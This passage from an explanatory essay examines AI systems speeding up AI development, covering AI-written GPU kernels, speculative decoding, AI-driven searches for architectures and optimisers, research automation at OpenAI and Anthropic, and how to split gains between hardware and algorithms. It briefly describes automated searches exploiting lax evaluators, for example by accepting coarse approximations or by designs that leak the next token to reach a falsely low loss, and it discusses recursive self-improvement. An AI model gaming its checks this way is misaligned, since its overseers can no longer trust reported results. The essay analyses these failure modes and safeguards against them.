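AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing tiles using only measured running times, with no description of the hardware. With this rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with rules designed by human experts. Google DeepMind reports that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

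The gap between the two percentages shows how much of the training time the kernel took up. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

For s = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.19, so a saving of 0.01 means f was about 0.053. If "23% faster" instead means the kernel took 23% less time, f was about 0.043. The kernel therefore took roughly 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast replacement could not have saved more than that. A 1% saving is still worth having, since it shortens a 100-day training run by a day, and finding it took AlphaEvolve days of automated experiments where experts would have needed weeks.

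AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level GPU instructions, which engineers seldom edit by hand because compilers have already optimised them heavily. The speedup for a whole model would again be smaller. If attention took a fifth of the running time, the total would fall by about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the schoolbook method takes 64 and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. This result is easy to confuse with the ones above, but it reduces the arithmetic itself, whereas Google DeepMind attributes the faster Gemini kernel to a better way of dividing up the work.

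The faster training kernel helped Google train the Gemini models that power AlphaEvolve itself. This is a modest form of self-improvement, because with the same data and number of training steps, the old kernel would have produced much the same model in 1% more time.

### The kernels for Jalapeño

A new chip design has very little software tuned for it. When the first samples of Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip, arrived in May 2026, the team had to make its kernels fast as well as correct. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference that an internal AI system started with working kernels and made them faster.

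The AI-written versions of selected blocks from GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Some blocks handled attention, and others were mixture-of-experts blocks, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. OpenAI cautions that the figures apply to these blocks and not to the full model. If the blocks took up half of the model's running time, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

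Infobae, citing OpenAI, reports a more dramatic gain in an attention test, where performance rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. This 287-fold improvement reflects the low starting point more than the AI's ability, since a kernel that uses 0.31% of a chip has not been tuned.

The final figure, 89% of the theoretical peak, is better evidence of skill. *AutoKernel* (2026), which presents another AI system for writing kernels, reports that the hand-written FlashAttention-2 reaches 50 to 73% of the peak on Nvidia's A100 chip, and that FlashAttention-3 reaches 85% on the later H100. Percentages from different chips are only roughly comparable, but 89% is at least as good as what leading human programmers have achieved. Even a perfect kernel doing the same arithmetic on the same chip could be only about 12% faster.

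Kernel gains are also tied to particular hardware. AI helps OpenAI decide where on Jalapeño to keep each piece of data and when to move it. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI may have to repeat this work if a later version of the chip has a different number of cores or a different network between them. Nvidia's software carries over to its newer chips more easily, but it won't necessarily run at the best speed on them.

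Better models seem to make this work much easier. OpenAI's Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that even his team was shocked by how much Codex, the company's coding agent, had improved between tape-out in November 2025 and the start of kernel optimisation in May. Using Codex, the team got three openly available models running at high performance within two months, though it had not originally planned for them. Here, better work by a model led to greater speed, the reverse of the usual worry about whether speed can produce quality.

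### Do the gains last outside the test?

A kernel can be very fast on the matrix sizes its author tested and slow on others. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warns that speed-ups measured on only a few sizes tend to shrink in real use. The paper describes KernelSeek, an AI system that wrote separate attention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell, two successive generations of Nvidia chips. On Hopper, its kernel was faster than Nvidia's cuDNN library in 111 of the 145 scenarios that cuDNN supports, and faster than the FlashInfer library in all 32 that FlashInfer supports.

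KernelSeek kept a slow, general kernel as a fallback for cases its fast code did not yet cover, so it never had to sacrifice correctness for speed. Several of its largest gains came from outside the kernel's main body. One problem was a copying step that delayed the program by about 38 microseconds on every call.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on Meta's production workloads, with development taking hours instead of weeks. In one case the system fused a matrix multiplication with the normalisation step that followed it, so the intermediate numbers could stay on the chip instead of travelling to main memory and back. None of the configurations Meta tested for this case became slower. These results suggest that the gains from AI-written kernels extend beyond small benchmarks, though their size varies a lot between operations.

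### Approximations and speculative decoding

Some ways of making a model faster do change what it computes. The most common is to lower its numerical precision. Many models use 16 bits to store each weight. A 4-bit format has only 16 codes for all possible values (usually with a scale shared by a group of weights), so a weight of 0.37 might be rounded to 0.5.

Using fewer bits per weight makes a model run much faster. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 0.5 at 4 bits, so the chip reads a quarter as much data. The arithmetic is also faster. Tom's Hardware lists Jalapeño at 13.4 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, compared with 3.4 quadrillion in an 8-bit one.

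Rounding the weights this coarsely gives a slightly different model, and its answers may be worse. Developers have to test how much worse, and a good result on school mathematics does not rule out a loss on something harder. Comparing two chips may not show this loss either, because if both run the 4-bit version, their scores can be equal even though the original model would have done better.

An AI searching for faster kernels may produce approximations if its evaluator allows them. For example, if the evaluator accepts any output within 1% of the correct one, the fastest acceptable kernel may be one that rounds more coarsely, and the search will tend to find it. The system in *AutoKernel* runs five stages of correctness checks on each candidate before deciding whether to keep it. A search can also improve a model's quality. Google DeepMind says that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve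 to double the training speed of one of its models while improving the model's quality. If the quality improved, at least some of the changes must have altered the model's outputs.

Speculative decoding looks like an approximation because it brings in a second, weaker model. This small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass. Checking several tokens at once takes little more time than generating one, because the chip spends most of that time reading the large model's weights, and it reads many of them only once per pass. ServeTheHome describes a version with seven draft steps and one large pass, which together produce up to eight tokens. If each guess had an 80% chance of acceptance, the average would be

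(1 − 0.8⁸) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.2 tokens per pass

The quality of the answers does not depend on the quality of the guesses, provided that the system uses the right rule for accepting them. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model assigns to a token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model assigns to it. The system accepts a guess x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The chance of getting x, from either an accepted guess or a replacement, is then

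min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

which is exactly the chance that the large model would have given it alone. A user may still receive a different answer than without speculative decoding, because the random draws fall differently, but every possible answer is as likely as before. Speculative decoding therefore preserves the probabilities of the outputs, while a faster kernel preserves each particular output (apart from rounding). Some developers loosen the rule and accept guesses that are merely close, and their versions really are approximations.

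The Jalapeño benchmarks give a rough idea of how much speculative decoding can speed up a model. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño completed requests 3.6 times as fast as Nvidia's GB300 system when neither used speculative decoding, and 2.2 times as fast when only the Nvidia system did. This implies that the technique made the Nvidia system about 1.6 times as fast.

### When speed buys better answers

The user of a faster model can spend the time saved on more attempts. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds 20% of the time, that the attempts are independent, and that a reliable checker can pick out a success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

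1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

If a model that had time for four attempts becomes twice as fast, it can make eight, and its success rate rises from 59% to 83% even though the individual attempts are no better. A faster kernel alone will usually raise the success rate by less, because it speeds up only part of the model. If the whole model becomes 1.25 times as fast, it can make five attempts instead of four, and the success rate rises to 67%.

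This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If a model always solves one fifth of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, its chance of solving a random problem is 20% whether it gets one attempt, eight or a thousand. Real sets of problems fall between this case and full independence, so more attempts help a good deal at first and then less and less.

The checker matters just as much. Without one, the user has no way to choose among the eight answers, and picking at random succeeds 20% of the time. Even a fairly good checker limits accuracy. If it accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong ones, an attempt has a 20% chance of being right and accepted, and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted. The first accepted answer is then right in 0.20 / 0.28, or about 71%, of cases, so a model that takes it cannot do better than that, however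 many attempts it makes.

Kernel writing meets both conditions well, since a computer can time a new kernel and compare its output with the old one's. AlphaEvolve also makes repeated attempts, but later ones can build on earlier ones. Faster inference would let it test more candidates in a day, unless running them took up most of the time. There may be no reliable way to check strategic advice or a philosophical argument. Extra speed could still let the model reason for longer before answering, but it would be harder to tell whether the longer reasoning was better.

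### Speed and quality of thought

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over chimpanzees or dolphins. The distinction matters for problems that a model never solves. If every attempt fails in the same way, more speed won't solve them, but a better model might do so on the first attempt.

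A faster kernel is a gain in speed, which Bostrom's list of goals puts under technological perfection. His chapter on superintelligence would support calling it cognitive enhancement only if the speed-up were enormous. A kernel that saves 1% of training time, or makes a few blocks 1.8 times as fast, is far too small a gain to qualify.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter similarly distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computation keeps getting faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become more intelligent. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer simulation. If the whole simulation sped up, its inhabitants would notice no change among themselves, but the outside world would seem to slow down. Under this distinction, a faster kernel contributes to a speed explosion and counts as technology rather than cognitive enhancement.

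Hutter's example also helps explain why a deadline made such a difference to the agent choosing among 1,000 plans. Speed is an advantage only relative to something that has not sped up, such as a human customer waiting for an answer or a competitor with slower chips. If two competing AI systems adopt the same kernel, neither gains time on the other, though both can do more thinking before an external deadline.

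Google could use the 1% of training time that AlphaEvolve saved to finish a Gemini model sooner, or it could keep the original finishing date and train the model for slightly more steps. Both runs would use the same kernel, but the extra steps would produce different weights.

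## New training methods

A new training method changes the steps that produce a model's weights, so it leads to different weights even if the amount of training stays the same. A faster kernel changes the weights only if developers use the saved time for more training.

### What goes into a training method

A training method includes the data, an architecture (the layout of the network's layers) and an optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). Later in training, developers usually add a reward, a score for the model's answers, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

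In the first stage, a language model practises predicting the next token of existing text. If it gave a probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25% and 0.69 for 50%. The training software calculates the slope g of the average loss with respect to each weight w. The simplest optimiser then moves the weight a small distance downhill:

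new w = w − η × g

With a slope of 2 and a step size η of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. Newer optimisers calculate the step from the slopes differently. Muon, for example, treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the step so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

Training with a different optimiser produces different weights, even with the same data. The resulting model gives different answers, so its developers can't check it by proving that its outputs match the old ones, as engineers did with AMD's rewritten circuits. They have to train the model and test it on a sample of tasks, and those tests may not reveal everything else that has changed, such as its goals.

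### How much computation a method saves

Test scores are poor units for comparing training methods, since five points on one test may reflect a greater gain in ability than five points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) converts gains into computation instead. The paper uses this measure for improvements that developers make after training, but it works for training methods too:

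1. Train a model with the old method, using an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the new method and the same C, and measure that.
3. Estimate C′, the computation that the old method would need to match the second model.

The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C, where C is the computation used by the new method and C′ is the computation the old method would need to reach the same score. Suppose the old method scores 60% on a test after 10²⁴ operations and the new one scores 66% after the same number. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 66%, the gain is 3. If the gain is the same at lower scores, the new method could reach 60% with a third of the 10²⁴ operations.

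The third step can be expensive because it may require a much larger training run, so researchers often settle for a lower bound on the gain. If the new model beats an existing one that took five times as much computation, the gain is at least fivefold. The measured gain also depends on the model family and the scale of the test.

### One saving, two uses

A method with a gain of 2 doubles effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Researchers often describe the effect on a model's loss with a formula like

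L = L∞ + A × E^(−α)

where E is effective compute and A is a constant. L∞ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible part. With an illustrative exponent α of 0.05, doubling E multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which is a fall of 3.4%. If L∞ is 1.70 and the reducible part is 0.50, the total loss falls from 2.200 to 2.183.

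The developer can take the benefit as a cheaper model, a better model or something in between.

| Physical computation used | Effective compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the old amount | Same as before | Same as before |
| 71% | 1.41 times | 1.7% lower |
| 100% | 2 times | 3.4% lower |

The first row fits Bostrom's definition of technological perfection, since the developer gets an equally good model from half the input. The last row looks like cognitive enhancement, because the new model predicts better and will probably make better decisions. Yet the invention is the same in all three rows, and the developer chooses among them only afterwards.

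The last row also fits the definition of technology, because a better model from the same computation is a more valuable output from the same input. So every row counts as technology, and the rows with a lower loss arguably also count as enhancement.

Even the case in the first row differs from a faster kernel, though. The model trained with less compute matches the old one's average loss but has different weights, and it may get different questions right.

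If the exponent is about 0.05, single inventions lower the loss only slightly. Halving the reducible part would take 20 doublings of effective compute, or about a million times as much. The extra 1% of training that AlphaEvolve's kernel could have allowed for Gemini would lower that part by 0.05%. A small change in average loss can still accompany a larger change in performance on particular tasks, so developers need to measure both.

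### An AI search for better architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that designs network architectures. It worked on linear attention, a family of alternatives to ordinary attention that keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. The computation they need therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of its length.

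ASI-ARCH used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models. In each round, one agent read earlier designs and notes from about 100 human papers, then proposed a new architecture and wrote its code. A second agent trained a small model with that architecture and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results for use in later rounds. Each architecture's score depended in equal parts on its loss, its test results and another language model's opinion of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

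A search like this can easily reward a faulty design. If an architecture accidentally lets the model see the next token while predicting it, the model will achieve a very low loss but be useless. ASI-ARCH therefore discarded any candidate whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline, and later checked that changing a token did not affect the network's calculations for earlier tokens.

The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. The candidates went through three stages:

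| Model size | Architectures tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters (weights) | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| 340 million | About 150 of the 1,350 | 105 beat the best human designs in the comparison |
| 1.3 billion | 5 of the 105 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points |

The last figure is an average over 14 accuracy tests. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests ASI-ARCH used during its search, but only 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues treat the second figure as evidence that the gains are not just overfitting. The improvement does seem real, but part of it seems specific to the familiar tests.

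The finalists' speed and memory use are a bigger problem for the comparison. They processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second during training than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. Every model at the last stage trained on 15 billion tokens. In the time the finalists took, DeltaNet could have trained on roughly 18 to 22 billion, so the finalists' compute-equivalent gain is smaller than the equal-token comparison implies and might be below 1. Better kernels for the new designs could recover some of the speed.

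A language model classified about half of ASI-ARCH's ideas as coming from the human papers, 38% as coming from the system's own experiments, and 10% as original. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments rose to 45% and the original share fell to 7%. ASI-ARCH seems to have made progress mainly by testing and recombining known techniques. Some of its rules also improved three other model families by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

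*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a newer search that accounts more fairly for compute. Sixteen AI agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, shared 80 rounds of research on models with about 150 million parameters, and the best design was then scaled up to 1.3 billion. Architectures that used more compute per token were trained on fewer tokens, so they had to learn enough from each token to make up for the difference. This is close to what compute-equivalent gain measures.

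### Data, optimisers and rewards

Other AI systems try to improve the remaining parts of a training method. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a successor to ASI-ARCH that also works on training data and algorithms. *AutoData* (2026) describes an agent that writes rules for choosing a model's training documents. The agent tested a few hundred candidate rules on a small GPT-2 model, and the best ones beat human-designed rules and continued to work at several larger sizes.

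The best public evidence of work on optimisers comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. By March 2026, contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 over 77 successive records. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that four of these records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Two of the four involved faster kernels, which sped up the existing method instead of replacing it. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but noted that recent human contributions were often similar. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a 21-fold speed-up in the contest, and deeper ones for a further factor of about 1.5.

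In another track of the contest, contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The score is the number of training steps, so a faster kernel gives no advantage. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes leaving two coding agents to work on this track for about two weeks in the spring. After roughly 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

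Both agents relied heavily on optimisers that people had posted online. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect describes the agents as very good at tuning and combining methods but poor at inventing them.

In a later comparison, Prime Intellect found that Claude Fable 5 had cut the number of steps from a starting point of 3,290 to 2,726. People had meanwhile lowered their own record to 2,600, so the model had closed about 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. If each step takes as much compute as before, the model's improvement is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2.

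AI agents can also adapt a model to a particular kind of task. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model and lets it choose the data and training strategy. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma 3 model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67%. This was a narrow task with a clear score, and the agents did worse on broader tasks. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that even powerful agents struggle to manage training, and that specialised tools raised their scores by 3 to 8 points on part of PostTrainBench.

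### Do the gains hold for larger models?

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more. Muon shows that a method from a small contest can succeed at that scale. A person invented it for the NanoGPT speedrun, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. There is less public evidence on how AI-discovered methods perform at that size.

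A gain can grow or shrink with scale if a new method changes the exponent in the loss formula. Raising α from 0.050 to 0.052 would multiply the compute-equivalent gain by about 1.7 for every million-fold increase in computation. Lowering it to 0.048 would divide the gain by about 1.7 over the same increase, so a method with a gain of 1.5 in small tests would fall to about 0.86 and be worse than the one it replaced. This change might be hard to detect in small tests, because at first the two curves have nearly the same slope.

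Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how agents running on Claude worked on a training problem from AI safety: how to get good performance from a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

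Testing every idea at full size would take far too much computing time. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), training even a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. At that rate, 1,773 experiments would take about 80,000 chip-hours. The paper identifies deciding what to try as a bottleneck for AI agents. It proposes having a second language model predict how experiments would turn out, so that an agent can practise choosing without running every experiment.

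Published successes may also give too favourable a picture. METR (2026) points out that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successful attempts, and that the contributions are hard to compare with the human effort involved.

### AI research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies with the largest models have evidence at full scale, though much of it concerns the work around a training method. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

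Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two that the Russian technology site iXBT took from the same report in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
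| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Building environments is probably the closest of these to designing a training method, because environments supply the tasks and often the rewards. The low figure for inference code is surprising given the success of AI-written kernels. One likely reason is that a computer can time and check a kernel on its own, while serving software has to work with many other systems.

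The rise since March may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers chose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes. The article also reports where the main ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they had developed some of the ideas in conversation with Codex. One said an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages still credited people with all the ideas they named.

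Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging. The company also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. The faster version must pass the same checks as the original. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code was and do not describe real training runs. Because the checks stay fixed, the test is closer to writing faster kernels than to inventing a training method.

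Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

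METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If both figures are roughly right, most of that extra productivity did not lead to faster progress, perhaps because experiments still take time and computation.

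Outsiders can't easily find out which methods were responsible. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

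### Modifying oneself or training a successor

An AI can become more capable without new training. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs its tools and controls what it can see. Changing the scaffolding can have large effects even when the model's weights stay the same, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard test, which deletes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with software that let it keep that reasoning.

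The model made much better decisions with the second set-up, so this is a clear example of cognitive enhancement in Bostrom's sense, even though the change was to ordinary software. Fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the model's existing weights through additional training. A full training run starts from scratch and leaves the old model unchanged.

| Change | Weights of the existing model | What becomes more capable |
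|---|---|---|
| Memory or scaffolding | Unchanged | The running system |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusted | A modified version of the model |
| New training run | Unchanged | A successor |

A new architecture usually requires training a successor model, because the old weights don't fit a network with different layers. Developers can use new data or a new optimiser either to train a successor or to continue training an existing model.

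People often describe this as self-improvement. OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which would include work on chips and kernels. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI's safety rules also have a category called "AI Self-Improvement". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the category's "High" threshold.

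In the experiments on training methods, the AI doing the research rarely improved itself. ASI-ARCH left o3 and GPT-4.1 unchanged, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max improved Gemma rather than itself. Bostrom's argument for cognitive enhancement is that it improves an agent's decisions, but training a successor doesn't improve the decisions of the AI that trains it. That AI uses computation and data to produce something that may be valuable to it, which is closer to the definition of technological perfection. The training run is cognitive enhancement for the AI that ordered it only if the successor counts as the same agent.

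## Dividing the gains between hardware and algorithms

When a company installs better chips and adopts a better training method in the same year, both contribute to a single improvement in its model. Researchers then have to work out how much of that improvement came from each.

### Effective compute

The standard approach uses effective compute, E, the product of physical computation, C, and algorithmic efficiency, A:

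E = C × A

If a developer uses four times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add, so each can be given a percentage share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows 2.83-fold. Together they increase effective compute about 11.6-fold a year. On the log scale, computation accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

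C grows when chips improve, but also when a company buys more chips or runs them for longer, so the physical half of the formula already combines two of Bostrom's goals, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

A faster kernel can count as a hardware gain or an algorithmic one, depending on how C is defined. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. If C is the number of operations the chips actually perform, a faster kernel raises C by letting them perform more in a day, even though only the code has changed. If C is the chips' theoretical capacity, the same gain counts toward A.

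The choice of unit also matters when measuring the chips themselves. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Someone who measured hardware by arithmetic alone might well credit the remaining factor of about 1.8 to software.

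Multiplying C by A also assumes that the two are independent, so that a threefold gain in efficiency is threefold on every chip and in training runs of every size. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, relies on effective compute, but Epoch AI concedes in the introduction that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how gains may vary with scale.

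### When two improvements help each other

Suppose a new chip alone would double the work an AI system does in an hour, and a new algorithm alone would triple it. If the two were independent, installing both would multiply the work by 6. But suppose the algorithm relies on an operation that the new chip does faster than the old one, so that together they multiply the work by 10.

| Order of counting | Credit to the chip | Credit to the algorithm |
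|---|---|---|
| Chip first | 2 | 5 |
| Algorithm first | 3.3 | 3 |
| Average of the two orders, on a log scale | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The credits in each row multiply to 10, apart from rounding. Whichever improvement comes second gets more credit, much more if it is the algorithm and slightly more if it is the chip.

The last row gives the square root of the product of the two credits, which for the chip is √(2 × 3.3) ≈ 2.6. This shares the extra factor of 10/6 evenly. An even split favours neither order, but it is a convention. Measuring the system with neither improvement, with each one alone and with both would still not show that an even split was correct.

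OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip together with the software that runs on it, so the chip's benchmark results don't include separate figures for hardware and software.

### Testing past inventions one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they studied algorithms alone. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had compared hundreds of historical models, which let them estimate the total gain but not precisely how much each invention contributed.

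To get a breakdown, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components one at a time, mostly for older versions. Each time, they measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| Position of the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 times |
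| Optimiser (AdamW) | 1.67 times |
| Method of encoding each token's position in the text | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, a formula that the network applies to numbers within each layer | 1.17 times |
| Schedule for changing the step size during training | Less than 1.05 times |

If the separate gains and the gain from replacing the pre-2017 type of network were independent, the total gain would be their product, 21.7. The measured total was 7.9. For four of the changes since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured total was 1.33.

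Their proposed explanation is an analogy with cars. If a mechanic put a Ford Model T's engine into a modern car, the engine might run much worse than it did in the Model T, because it wouldn't suit the parts around it. Someone who swaps one part at a time will therefore overestimate how much each part contributed to the progress of cars.

The chip and the algorithm in the example above behave in the same way. Removing the chip from the finished system cuts its performance from 10 to 3, a factor of 3.3. Removing the algorithm cuts it from 10 to 2, a factor of 5. These factors multiply to 16.7, although the finished system is only 10 times as good as the original.

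The size of the gap depends partly on the measurement method. The totals of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Using individual runs instead gives 5.9 and 2.7. Both are still lower than multiplication would give, but the shortfall for the changes since 2017 is much smaller.

### An advantage that grows with scale

The total of 7.9 is far below 22,000, and adding other researchers' estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts networks and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises it only to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the remaining progress came from inventions that help more as training runs get larger.

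Their main example is the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

Here A is a constant for each design, not the efficiency factor above. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how much computation the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C operations. The ratio between the two amounts, which is the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, is proportional to

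C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computation. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

The total of 7.9 is the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the modern Transformer's at a fairly high loss. At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, the ratio was 29. Extending the curves to the scale of 2017's models gives a ratio of about 77.

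At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better way of dividing computation between larger models and more data multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else they count multiplies it by another 2.6. The total in the revised version of their paper is 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain.

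Whether hardware or algorithms contributed more can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law to mean a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years, far less than the algorithmic gains of 3,360-fold or 22,000-fold. But for training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, they calculate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, so the developer of a very small model would have gained more from hardware.

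It is also hard to give a single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more computation than the year before and otherwise changes nothing. Its algorithms seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, because the additional computation keeps widening the Transformer's lead. But they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate by that measure is zero. Neither measurement is wrong, but the developer has discovered nothing since the first year. The growth in the first measurement is an effect of C, even though it appears under A in the formula.

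The finding of zero growth in the second measurement depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts networks have the same twofold advantage at every scale. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers in its essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in which the advantage grows with computation. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. If either is right, the second measurement would also show growth, and even more of the apparent progress in algorithms would have depended on larger training runs.

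### Small experiments and long curves

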